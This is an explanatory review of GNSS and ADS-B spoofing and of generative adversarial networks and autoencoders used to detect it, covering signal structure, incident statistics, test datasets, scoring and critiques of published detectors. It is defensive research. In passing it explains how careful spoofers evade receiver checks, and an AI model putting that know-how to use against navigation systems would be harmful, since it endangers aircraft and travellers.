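# Detecting GNSS and ADS-B spoofing with generative adversarial networks

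## Satellite navigation, aircraft broadcasts and how each can be falsified

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS or the European Galileo, is a constellation of satellites whose radio signals let a receiver compute its position and the time. Aircraft use these signals to navigate, and most airliners broadcast the resulting position about twice a second to air traffic control and other aircraft through Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). The formats of both kinds of signal are public, and most civil receivers cannot check who sent them, so someone with a suitable transmitter can counterfeit either. GNSS spoofing means transmitting counterfeit navigation signals that make a receiver compute a false position or time. ADS-B spoofing means injecting false aircraft broadcasts or altering real ones.

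Researchers have trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to recognise counterfeit GNSS and ADS-B signals. A GAN consists of two neural networks, a generator that learns to imitate a set of data and a discriminator that learns to tell the imitations from the real data. A network trained mostly on authentic signals might detect kinds of counterfeit that no one has recorded yet. How well this works depends largely on which signal is counterfeited and what the counterfeit changes in it.

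### From a satellite's code to a position

Each GPS satellite marks its signal with its own ranging code, a fixed sequence of plus and minus ones that resembles random noise. One element of the sequence is a chip. The civil C/A code has 1,023 chips and repeats every millisecond, so the signal travels about 293 metres in the time one chip lasts. Psiaki and Humphreys, in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, write the received signal as a sum with one term for each satellite:

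y(t) = Re Σᵢ Aᵢ · Dᵢ(t − τᵢ) · Cᵢ(t − τᵢ) · exp(j[ωt − φᵢ])

Here Aᵢ is the amplitude of the signal from satellite i, Cᵢ is its ranging code, and Dᵢ is a much slower stream of data bits that describes the satellite's orbit and clock. The delay τᵢ is the code phase. The carrier wave has frequency ω and phase φᵢ.

GNSS signals reach the ground weaker than the background noise. To find one, the receiver generates its own copy of the satellite's code, shifts the copy by a trial delay, multiplies it with the incoming signal and adds up the products. The positive and negative products nearly cancel unless the delay is right, when they add up to a correlation peak, roughly a triangle that falls to almost nothing one chip to either side. The copy must also match the signal's carrier frequency, which changes with the relative motion of satellite and receiver (the Doppler shift). The receiver therefore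 searches a grid of delays and Doppler shifts for a peak clearly above the noise, a step called acquisition.

The receiver then has to follow the peak as it moves. It correlates the signal with two copies, one slightly early and one slightly late. If the two results are equal, the peak lies midway between the copies. If one result is larger, the receiver shifts both copies in that direction. A similar loop follows the carrier. The receiver also estimates the carrier-to-noise ratio, which is the signal's power divided by the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth.

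From the code phase and the time marks in the data bits, the receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive, and multiplies by the speed of light. The result is a pseudorange, a distance that contains an error common to all satellites because the receiver's clock does not run on GPS time:

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + c·b + εᵢ

The satellite's position sᵢ is known, c is the speed of light and εᵢ represents the remaining errors. The unknowns are the three coordinates of the receiver's position x and the clock offset b, so four satellites are enough to solve for them. With a fifth, the receiver can check whether the pseudoranges are consistent. Aviation receivers run this check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which can also identify and exclude a faulty satellite when six are available (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating Turbulence*).

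### What jamming and spoofing do to the signal

Jamming, the simpler kind of interference, floods the band with radio energy, so the carrier-to-noise ratio drops sharply and the receiver loses its satellites. Pilots usually notice at once, and the aircraft falls back on ground beacons and inertial sensors. A spoofed receiver keeps working but outputs a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit. For that reason, the airlines' association IATA rates spoofing as the greater safety risk in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026).

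The antenna of a spoofed receiver picks up the sum of the authentic signals, the counterfeits and noise. Each counterfeit carries the same ranging code as the satellite it imitates, so it produces its own correlation peak, which causes most of the traces that detectors look for. The authentic and counterfeit peaks are distinct if they are far enough apart, but closer together they merge into one peak that is too wide or lopsided. The carrier-to-noise ratio may rise or fluctuate. Code phase and Doppler may jump or become inconsistent with each other, and the computed clock offset may drift faster than the receiver's own clock could.

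RAIM catches only crude spoofing, in which the false pseudoranges are inconsistent with one another. A competent spoofer transmits a whole set of signals consistent with the same false position. In the most careful attacks, the counterfeit correlation peaks start out aligned with the authentic ones and then move away without the receiver losing lock. Even these attacks can leave brief evidence, because two signals of similar strength can drift in and out of phase. Psiaki and Humphreys note that the measured amplitude and phase may swing unusually widely while this happens.

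Interference in the field can be much cruder. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)'s *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reprints measurements submitted by six states around the Baltic. The interfering signals, which came from both jammers and spoofers, measured between −120 and −80 dBm, compared with −160 to −130 dBm for the satellite signals. The scale is logarithmic, so even the weakest interference had ten times the power of the strongest authentic signal.

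### What an ADS-B message contains

An ADS-B message lasts 120 microseconds. After a short preamble, which receivers use to synchronise, come 112 bits, which Ying, Mazer and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks*, break down as follows:

| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Downlink format | 5 | Type of transmission |
| Capability | 3 | An additional identifier |
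| ICAO address | 24 | The number that identifies the aircraft |
| Data | 56 | Position and altitude, or velocity, or identification |
| Parity | 24 | A check for transmission errors |

Nothing in this list is secret. The address is a plain number, and anyone who knows the published format can compute the parity bits for their own message, so a correct parity field shows only that the message arrived undamaged. Cryptographic signatures would solve the problem in principle, but Ying and colleagues point out that they would require protocol changes or additional messages, and a way to distribute keys to every aircraft and ground station. Among satellite systems, Galileo now authenticates its navigation messages, but the large manufacturers' avionics rely on GPS alone, according to Felux and colleagues.

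Aircraft also broadcast a Navigation Integrity Category (NIC), a code for the radius within which their true position should lie. A value of 8 means a radius of less than 75 metres, and 0 means that it exceeds 20 nautical miles or is unknown. Most airliners normally send 8 or 9, according to *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026), a white paper from PNT Labs, an Australian test facility, and the surveillance company Aireon. Jamming lowers the value, but spoofing may not, because the aircraft computes it from signals that its receiver has accepted as genuine.

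### One aircraft, three kinds of false position

Suppose an airliner is crossing the Black Sea at 900 kilometres an hour when its symbol on a controller's screen jumps 300 kilometres inland and starts moving in slow circles. There are three different explanations.

When counterfeit satellite signals deceive an aircraft's receiver, the transponder still works properly but broadcasts a false position. Most aircraft broadcast the GPS position without blending in data from inertial sensors, so the error goes straight into the message. The track can reveal the spoofing by showing movement no airliner could make, such as a jump of 300 kilometres in a second, or circles flown at a speed at which no airliner cruises. Lo, Liu and colleagues describe another clue in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*. Aircraft measure altitude by air pressure as well as by GPS, and the gap between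 the two normally changes slowly, but spoofing can shift the GPS altitude abruptly while the pressure reading stays the same. Other aircraft in the area are likely to report the same false position, since even a spoofer aimed at drones reaches every receiver in range. Public maps of GNSS interference are compiled from many such reports.

The radio signal still comes from the real aircraft. If several receivers pick up the same message, the differences in arrival time give a position independent of GPS, which Aireon compares with the reported one. Aireon sells this service, but the principle is long established in surveillance and does not rest on the company's claims.

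**Someone else has forged the messages.** A transmitter on the ground is sending messages under the airliner's address, while the airliner's own receiver works normally. The evidence is mostly in the radio signal. Arrival times and Doppler shift point to the forger's transmitter, and the waveform may differ slightly from that of a real transponder. The real aircraft keeps broadcasting, so the same address appears in two places. Neighbouring aircraft are unaffected. A duplicate address does not prove forgery, though, because PNT Labs also lists duplicates among the signatures of GNSS interference.

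A forged message can look normal. The circles in the example are easy for a controller to notice, but the forger could have sent a smooth track at a normal speed, with a NIC of 8. Ying and colleagues distinguish three variants. An attacker can replay recorded messages or invent a "ghost" aircraft, and a real aircraft can transmit under another's address. The last case is difficult because only the identity is false, while the reported position may be correct and radar confirms that something is there.

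A defective receiver or transponder can also produce position jumps and poor integrity values. A fault should follow the aircraft from region to region, while reports from nearby aircraft stay normal. IATA asks airlines to rule out equipment failure before they report interference. Felux and colleagues keep a false location only if several aircraft report it, which removes isolated faults but also discards any spoofing that affected a single aircraft.

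In practice the first and third cases are hard to tell apart, because spoofing can impair a receiver for hours. Felux and colleagues followed 397 transatlantic flights that had been spoofed over the Black Sea in the summer of 2024. One in ten was still broadcasting severely reduced navigation performance when it reached oceanic airspace. An observer who sees only the Atlantic part of such a flight can't distinguish the effects of spoofing from a broken receiver.

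The design of a detector depends on which of these cases it is meant to catch. A detector that examines radio waveforms can expose forged broadcasts, but it will miss a real aircraft whose GNSS receiver has been spoofed, because the transponder is genuine. Examining tracks instead can catch that aircraft but may well miss a careful forgery. A claim to "detect spoofing" in aircraft data is therefore of little use unless it specifies which case it covers.

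### How common interference is

Widespread GNSS spoofing of airliners began in the autumn of 2023. Felux and colleagues counted the flights that showed signs of spoofing in ADS-B data from 1 January to 12 December 2024. Around May the count levelled off at between 1,000 and 1,500 flights a day, with a peak slightly above 1,500. From about September it was under 500, mainly because spoofing had decreased in the Middle East and around the Black Sea, where traffic is dense. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows*, which draws on data from the same Zurich group, reports a rise from 200 flights a day in the first quarter of 2024 to around 900 in the second.

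According to Hunt's CNN report, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Benoit Figuet, one of the researchers behind the 2024 count, put the number at around 900 flights a day in April 2026. This suggests that the decline of late 2024 did not last, but the figure is for "GPS interference", which may include jamming, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier counts.

Barodzka (2026), in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*, reports over 1,500 affected flights a day for 2025 and more than 122,000 for the first four months of that year. The second figure appears to be regional, since the monthly counts the Baltic states reported to ICAO for six control regions, from Poland to Finland, add up to 122,607 flights between January and April 2025, or about 1,020 a day. These counts cover all interference, which the states inferred from degraded integrity values.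 In those regions the share of affected flights rose from 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025. Confirmed spoofing affected far fewer flights in at least one place, with a spoofer at Rostov accounting for 293 in four months.

Airlines' own records also show GPS signal losses increasing, though only slightly in 2025. IATA counted 39.9 per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 in 2025. Careen's late-2026 presentation, *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, reports a 60% increase in loss events since 2023. A lost signal suggests jamming more than spoofing, but reported spoofing incidents have risen by 193% since 2023 and jamming incidents by 67%, according to IATA data cited in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*.

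Crews do not report most spoofing incidents. The European regulator EASA recorded about 6,000 for 2025, and RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times what crews report. That would be about 300,000 a year, or just over 800 a day, which is roughly similar to Figuet's figure. In the United States, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026 by the congressional auditor GAO, found that the aviation authority has no continuous monitoring of its own and investigates only after someone reports an incident.

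All these numbers concern only satellite signals. Researchers who want examples of forged ADS-B messages generally have to make them. Ying and colleagues recorded authentic messages outdoors and transmitted their own forgeries inside an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio waves. This is safe, but a network trained on the two sets could learn to tell the chamber from open air as well as forged messages from authentic ones.

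### The recordings and the aircraft data

The most widely used test data for GNSS spoofing is the Texas Spoofing Test Battery (TEXBAT), a public set of raw radio recordings of civil GPS signals. According to UT Radionavigation Lab's *Texas Spoofing Test Battery (TEXBAT)*, it contains two clean recordings, one from a stationary antenna and one from a moving antenna, and eight spoofing scenarios, ds1 to ds8. The first six scenarios date from 2012 and the last two from 2015.

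Scenario ds7, usually written DS-7, starts from the clean stationary recording and shifts the receiver's time but not its position. The counterfeit signals match the authentic ones in power, as in the earlier scenario ds3, so signal strength doesn't jump. In DS-7 they are also aligned with the authentic signals in carrier phase, which removes much of the beating between the two that would otherwise reveal the attack. Scenario ds8 is the same attack, except that the spoofer treats the data bits as if they were unpredictable and guesses each one in real time.

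OAKBAT, a later collection of the same kind from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has recordings of Galileo as well as GPS. Both batteries are small datasets for machine learning, because the millions of samples that a recording can yield all come from one receiver set-up and one attack.

ADS-B research, by contrast, has an enormous amount of data but hardly any labels. The OpenSky Network, a volunteer project, began in 2013 with eight receivers in Switzerland and Germany. It now has more than 7,000 registered receivers and had stored over 35 trillion aircraft messages by 2025. It is useful for security work because it keeps individual messages, whereas commercial flight trackers aggregate them. Each receiver has a range of 400 to 500 kilometres at most, so the network collects little data from the oceans and polar regions.

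No one has labelled which messages in the OpenSky data are false. A researcher who uses a month of this data as a sample of normal traffic will also include false positions broadcast by aircraft whose GNSS receivers were spoofed, and there were many of these over the Black Sea in mid-2024. The forged messages in such studies tend to be real tracks that the researcher has altered.

### How to score a detector

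Most detectors discussed here produce an anomaly score, which measures how poorly a sample fits a model of authentic data. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every sample that scores above it. The detection probability is the share of spoofed samples that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of authentic samples that it flags. Ying and colleagues report a detection probability of 99.34% at a false-alarm rate of 0.43% for their detector, which is an ordinary neural-network classifier rather than a GAN.

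The 0.43% false alarm rate is per message. An aircraft that sends two position messages a second would therefore set off about 31 false alarms an hour if every flagged message raised an alarm. A real system would wait for several flags in a row, which would change its error rates.

Lowering the detection threshold catches more spoofed samples but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detection probability against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the ROC-AUC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen spoofed sample scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one, counting ties as half. A detector that guesses has an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an ROC-AUC of 1.

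ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it can hide poor detection at the low false-alarm rates that users care about. For example, a detector might score 5% of authentic samples, perhaps those from a noisy antenna, above every spoofed sample and the other 95% below every spoofed sample. Its ROC-AUC would be 0.95, but it would detect no spoofed samples at any threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%.

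## How a generative adversarial network can act as a detector

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) as a way to generate realistic data, such as images of faces and handwritten digits. Researchers later used them to detect counterfeits. The discriminator already does something similar during training, but most of the difficulties in using it as a detector arise because it learns from the generator's counterfeits rather than an attacker's.

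### The objective and one round of training

The generator G turns a set of random numbers z into an artificial sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is real. A single quantity V governs the training of both networks:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real samples x in the first term and over random inputs z in the second. The first term is high when D gives real samples values near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated samples values near 0. Confident mistakes lower V sharply. For example, a real sample with a value of 0.9 contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1, but one with a value of 0.1 contributes about −2.3. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. The generator affects only the second term, which falls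 when D gives its samples higher values.

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of real samples and a batch of random inputs, and run the random inputs through the generator.
2. Compute D for the real and the generated samples, and change the discriminator's weights slightly in the direction that raises V.
3. Draw new random inputs, keep the discriminator fixed, and change the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers V.

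The generator never receives real data. It improves only by following the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change a generated sample slightly to raise the discriminator's output.

This gradient can be too weak early in training, when the generated samples are so poor that D is close to 0 for all of them and log(1 − D) is almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which keeps the same equilibrium but gives much stronger early gradients.

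### What the best possible discriminator computes

Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator trains to perfection. Let p_real(x) and p_generated(x) be the probability densities of real and generated samples at x. The contribution of x to V is then p_real(x)·log D(x) + p_generated(x)·log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the maximum:

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

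If real samples are three times as common as generated ones around x, D(x) is 0.75. D(x) depends on the ratio of the two densities, so it does not measure how common x is in real data. A value that is rare in real data still gets a score near 1 if the generator produces it far less often.

A perfect generator has the same density as the real data, so D(x) is one half everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only optimum, assuming the networks can represent any function. With the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

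In theory, successful training leaves a discriminator that can't tell real samples from generated ones. Some spoofed signals may be samples that neither the real source nor the generator ever produces. For these, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

*Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes how the discriminator's ability to detect anomalies changes during training. Early on, the generator's nearly random outputs serve as weak anomalies, and the discriminator learns a loose boundary around the normal data. The boundary tightens as the outputs improve. Late in training, the discriminator's output D approaches one half and detection gets worse.

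*GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues that, in practice, a converged discriminator still gives high values to training samples and low values to samples far from them, because a real training set is a finite list of samples that a generator with continuous output can only approximate. But the high values may be due to memorisation. A study of image GANs quoted in the forum post *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* found that discriminators correctly classified over 98% of their training images but only 50–55% of real images held out of training. Such a discriminator, used as a detector at the same threshold, would flag nearly half of all new authentic samples as spoofed.

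### Three defensive uses

The simplest approach is to use the discriminator as a classifier and flag any sample whose discriminator score, D(x), is below a threshold. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) calls this seemingly logical, since the generator is trained to produce samples with high scores. *GNSS Spoofing Jamming Detection Based on Generative Adversarial Network* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applies the adversarial idea to the acquisition stage of a receiver.

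A GAN can also provide an anomaly score based on reconstruction. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, built a detector of this type, AnoGAN, to find signs of disease in retinal scans. They trained it on a million image patches from healthy eyes. To score a new patch x, the program searches for the input z whose output G(z) looks most like x, adjusting z 500 times. The score is

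A(x) = (1 − λ)·R(x) + λ·F(x)

R(x) is the total pixel difference between x and the closest match the generator can produce. F(x) is the difference between the outputs of an intermediate layer of the discriminator for the two images. The weight λ was 0.1. Because the generator learned only from healthy tissue, it should not be able to produce a close match for a diseased patch.

AnoGAN reached an ROC-AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the discriminator's output alone. At thresholds where both wrongly flagged about 10% of healthy patches, AnoGAN detected 73% of the diseased patches and the discriminator 51%. The discriminator's internal features therefore appear more useful than its output. According to *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (2018), one reason is that a discriminator that compares reconstructions with the originals can do no better than chance once the reconstructions are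 good enough.

Another possible anomaly score is the output of a critic, which replaces the discriminator in a Wasserstein GAN. A critic f can output any number, and its training maximises

E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

under the condition that f(x) never changes faster than x itself. The maximum equals the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one would have to shift the generated samples to turn their distribution into the real one. Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, chose this variant at Airbus partly because the distance shows whether training is converging, while an ordinary GAN's loss curve is hard to interpret.

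The remaining use is to generate extra training data for a separate classifier. *Machine Learning in NextG Networks via Generative Adversarial Networks* (Ayanoglu, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu) describes a common procedure in which researchers first train a conditional GAN and then train the classifier on real and synthetic samples together. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a class label, so the generator can produce samples of a chosen class.

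Whether this helps is controversial. A generator learns the statistics of its training set, so its samples may contain no new information, although Ayanoglu and colleagues also cite studies in which recognition of radio signals improved. A generator also needs recordings of spoofing attacks before it can produce more of them. Training one on the DS-7 recording would yield variants of DS-7, which might make a classifier more stable but would not prepare it for a different attack. GANs are also not purely defensive, since researchers have studied using them to imitate signals.

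### How autoencoders and VAEs differ from GANs

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a sample into a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the sample from the code. Training minimises the difference between the sample and its reconstruction, and this difference also serves as the anomaly score. If all the training samples are authentic, the network learns to compress what they have in common, so a spoofed sample should have a higher score.

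A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, replaces the single code with a probability distribution. For each sample the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the code is z = μ + σ·ε, where ε is random noise. Training maximises

L = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs x well from its code. The second is a penalty that grows as the distribution of codes for x, q(z|x), differs more from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a bell curve around zero. The penalty keeps the codes in a known region, so decoding a random z from that region produces a new, plausible sample.

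A VAE can generate data as a GAN does, but its output tends to be blurry, as Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Generative AI for Secure Physical Layer Communications*. Neither a VAE nor an ordinary autoencoder has a discriminator. A basic GAN has no encoder, so AnoGAN has to search for a matching z. Later versions add an encoder to avoid the search, and hybrids such as the VAE-GAN train a VAE's decoder against a discriminator.

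An autoencoder can miss anomalies by reconstructing them too accurately. Schlegl and colleagues also tested an autoencoder trained with a discriminator, and its ROC-AUC was only 0.73 because it tended to reproduce the diseased patches too. A GAN's generator is less prone to this because it never receives the suspicious sample as input.

Results on radio signals are mixed. Ayanoglu and colleagues trained a faster version of AnoGAN on one type of radio modulation at a time, using ten other types as anomalies. The average ROC-AUC over eleven such tests was 0.706 for the best GAN variant and 0.608 for a convolutional autoencoder. The GAN did better in nine of the eleven, reaching 0.98 in one. But when it was trained on single-sideband AM, its ROC-AUC was 0.088, meaning it rated the other modulations as more normal than its own training type in 91% of comparisons. The autoencoder scored 0.502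 on the same test, no better than chance. The researchers call these results "very initial".

### Unstable training and mode collapse

The two networks have to improve at a similar pace. If the generator trains too long against an unchanged discriminator, it may turn many different inputs z into nearly the same output because that output scores well, a failure called mode collapse. Haloui and colleagues produced it with a simple dataset of 100,000 points in seven clusters around a circle. Their standard GAN ended up generating points near only one cluster. A Wasserstein GAN covered all seven but also generated some points outside them.

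In a detector that relies on reconstruction, mode collapse causes false alarms. If the authentic data include both stationary and moving receivers but the generator reproduces only the stationary ones, every moving receiver will look anomalous. A collapsed generator also trains the discriminator poorly. *adVAE* (2019) notes that GANs with mode collapse usually fail to learn the boundary of the normal data well.

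### The case for GANs, premise by premise

Recordings of spoofing attacks are scarce. The argument for using GANs against spoofing is that a generator can produce samples that stand in for the missing attacks, and that a discriminator trained against those samples will therefore recognise real attacks.

According to *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025), real-world spoofing data are hard to obtain, and varied data from different parts of the world are even harder to obtain. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Adversarial Scheme Based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Digital Twin Vehicular Networks*, list "the lack of abnormal data" among the problems their adversarial method is meant to solve. But this scarcity doesn't by itself justify using a GAN. The 2025 study simulated two types of attack at random places on Earth and trained ordinary sequence models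 on the simulated data, and an autoencoder trained on authentic signals needs no attack data.

It is less clear that generated samples can stand in for attacks. They differ from authentic data for most of the training, and *adVAE* describes them as potential outliers that help the discriminator to draw a boundary. But they differ only in the features that the generator has not yet learned to reproduce, whereas a spoofed GNSS signal differs in physical features, such as a second correlation peak or a clock offset that drifts too fast. The training objective does not make generated samples differ in the same ways as attacks, and further training makes them more like authentic signals, not more like attacks.

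Even in a very simple case, the discriminator can fail to recognise real attacks. Suppose that each sample is a single number. Real samples follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator's samples follow N(2,1) at this stage of training. The formula for the best discriminator then reduces to D(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(2x − 2)).

| x | Density in real data | Density in generated data | D(x) | Distance from real mean |
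|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 0.9997 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.242 | 0.018 | 3 |

The values 3 and −3 are equally rare in real data, but the discriminator rejects 3, which the generator often produces, and accepts −3 with near certainty. It even rates −3 as more likely to be real than 0, the most typical real value. A critic would make the same error, because the best critic in this example is f(x) = −x, which also rises steadily as x decreases.

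A score based on distance from the real mean of 0 is the same for 3 and −3. This comparison of the two methods uses thresholds that each flag 5% of real samples. The attacks follow either N(2,1), like the generated data, or N(−2,1).

| Score | Detection probability, attacks around 2 | Detection probability, attacks around −2 | ROC-AUC, around 2 | ROC-AUC, around −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 64% | 0.01% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
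| Distance from real mean | 52% | 52% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The discriminator is the better detector if the attacks resemble the generator's output, but it is far worse than guessing if they lie on the opposite side of the genuine data. Haloui and colleagues quote the inventor of GANs, who says the discriminator is "not a generalized detector of weird things" and is useful for detecting anomalies only if the generator's output resembles the expected ones.

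Distance from the mean has weaknesses too. An attack that produces a value of 0.5 would pass both tests, because that value is normal. The mean can also be a bad reference point. If the data form seven clusters around a circle, the mean lies at the centre, where there are no real data, so an impossible value there would get the most normal score. Autoencoders and reconstruction-based GANs are attempts to measure distance from the authentic data as a whole instead of from a single point.

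One remedy is to train the discriminator against several generators. If half of the generated samples in the example came from N(2,1) and half from N(−2,1), D would be about 0.035 at both 3 and −3 and still 0.88 at 0. *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* combines several GANs, and *adVAE* describes a method called MO-GAAL, which uses several generators and stops training them before they converge. Two generators can cover both sides of a single feature, but a stretch of radio signal or a flight track consists of many numbers, and an attack can depart from normal in any combination of them.

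The experiments of Haloui and colleagues suggest that the critic's usefulness as a detector depends on the number of dimensions in the data. Their critic looked useful on the seven clusters, where each sample is two numbers. But when they trained a Wasserstein GAN on 784-pixel images of the digits 1 to 9, its critic could not pick out zeros. Reconstruction with the same kind of GAN and an added encoder did much better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 97% for zeros (precision is the share of flagged samples that really are anomalous). When other digits served as the anomaly, the figure ranged from 51% to 90%.

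The method did less well on time series, the form that most GNSS and ADS-B data take. On motion data from smartphones, reconstruction error did not separate walking downstairs from other activities. With a simpler network and only three of the nine sensor channels, the detector reached 70% when the anomaly was a person lying down.

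## GAN detectors for satellite navigation signals

Most GAN detectors for GNSS spoofing date from 2021 to 2024. They work at different stages of the receiver's processing. Some examine raw radio samples, some the receiver's search for correlation peaks, and others the positions and times it computes. A spoofed signal leaves different traces at each stage, so the published figures measure performance on quite different tasks.

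### Correlation peaks at acquisition

Li and colleagues placed their GAN at acquisition, when the receiver searches for each satellite's correlation peak. An ordinary receiver accepts the highest peak, so a spoofer usually transmits with more power than reaches the ground from the satellite. The receiver then finds the counterfeit peak and keeps tracking it. The GAN's discriminator examines the correlation results and classifies them as authentic or spoofed.

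In simulations, the detector's detection probability was above 98% when the code phases of the authentic and counterfeit signals differed by more than 0.5 chip. Half a C/A chip lasts just under half a microsecond, which corresponds to a difference of about 147 metres in the measured distance to one satellite. The resulting position error can be different, because a spoofer that delays every satellite's signal equally changes the receiver's clock but not its calculated position.

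The closer the authentic and counterfeit peaks are, the more their sum looks like a single peak. Suppose the authentic signal produces a triangular peak of height 1, the counterfeit produces one of height 2, and their carriers are in phase, so the heights add. If the peaks are more than one chip apart, the sum has two maxima. If they are closer, the authentic peak is only a bend in the side of the larger one. At half a chip, the sum has a height of 2.0 at the bend and 2.5 at the top, so it is clearly lopsided. At a tenth of a chip, or 29 metres, the heights are 2.8 and 2.9, and the sum is hard to distinguish from a single triangle, especially once noise and the receiver's filters have blurred it.

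Spoofing is therefore harder to detect when the peaks are less than half a chip apart, as they are at the start of a careful attack, when the counterfeit peaks are aligned with the authentic ones. A signal that bounces off a building arrives some tens of metres late and bends the peak in much the same way, so a detector sensitive enough to catch small separations may also flag ordinary reception in a city. A receiver that is already tracking its satellites does not need to repeat acquisition, so it would have to run the search again in the background to detect a smooth takeover.

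Li and colleagues write that their method also works when the counterfeit is closely synchronised with the real signal. Later surveys rate the method differently. *Agentic Satellite-Augmented Low-Altitude Economy and Terrestrial Networks* (2025) describes what appears to be the same method and credits it with recognising spoofing even when the usual correlation features are suppressed. Zhao and colleagues agree that it detects counterfeits with small delays but call its overall performance "not remarkable".

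Their reason seems to be a comparison with a convolutional neural network (CNN), an ordinary classifier that searches its input for local patterns. The GAN performed about as well as the CNN, with a slight advantage mainly at separations of half a chip or more, where detection is easier. If adversarial training prepared a detector for subtle counterfeits, one would expect the advantage to appear below half a chip. The training and test data came from the same GPS receiver code, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of such detectors in real conditions still needs investigation. The 98% detection probability also means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

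### Raw signals and hardware fingerprints

Roy, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *GANSAT*, recorded raw GPS signals at five places in the Florida panhandle using a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio that processes signals in software. They then built a spoofer from another such radio and open-source software, and used it in a laboratory to imitate GPS reception at the same five places. The GAN separated spoofed from real signals with 99.5% accuracy. A second set of neural networks, meant for use where normal GPS positioning fails, estimated the location from the raw signal and was correct every time.

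Roy and colleagues explain these results with a hardware fingerprint. Each transmitter distorts its waveform in a slightly different way because of small differences between electronic components, and researchers have long used such distortions to recognise individual radios. A GPS antenna receives several satellites at once, and which ones it receives depends on the place and the time. The mixture of their distortions should therefore be characteristic of that place and time, and a spoofer that produces all the signals with one device should not be able to reproduce it. The researchers describe the fingerprint as an intuition about what the network learns implicitly, since they did not measure each satellite's distortions and give them to the network.

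The accuracy figures are consistent with the intuition, but also with simpler explanations. The spoofed signals all came from one device in a laboratory, so the network could have learned to recognise that device, its signal strength or the laboratory's radio environment. Ying and colleagues' ADS-B experiment, whose forgeries came from an anechoic chamber, has the same weakness. A raw GPS recording is also mostly noise, much of it from the receiver. Each satellite's signal is weaker than the noise, and the satellite's distortions are only a small part of that signal.

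The perfect location estimates are not conclusive either. GPS satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, so places within one region have nearly the same satellites in view at any moment. The mixture of satellite fingerprints would hardly differ between such places unless the recordings were made at different times, in which case the network may have identified the recording session rather than the place. The task was also easier because there were only five places to distinguish.

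This idea can be tested because the GPS constellation returns to nearly the same arrangement over a given place every 23 hours and 56 minutes. If the network recognises the satellites, a recording made four minutes earlier the next day should match the original fingerprint, and one made six hours after the original should not. If it recognises the receiver or the surroundings, the time of the recording should not matter.

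### Vehicle motion and power-grid timing

A detector can also ignore the radio signal and check whether the receiver's output makes sense. Liu and colleagues did this for cars using a digital twin, a software model of the vehicle continuously updated with its data. They wanted to avoid the cost of extra anti-spoofing hardware and work within the limited computing power inside a car.

The detector receives latitude, longitude, speed, steering angle and forward acceleration. These quantities constrain one another. If the position reported by satellite navigation curves while the steering wheel is straight, one of the two measurements is wrong. A spoofer controls only the satellite signal, so it cannot easily keep the rest of the data consistent with a false track. However, a slow enough drift may stay within the sensors' normal errors.

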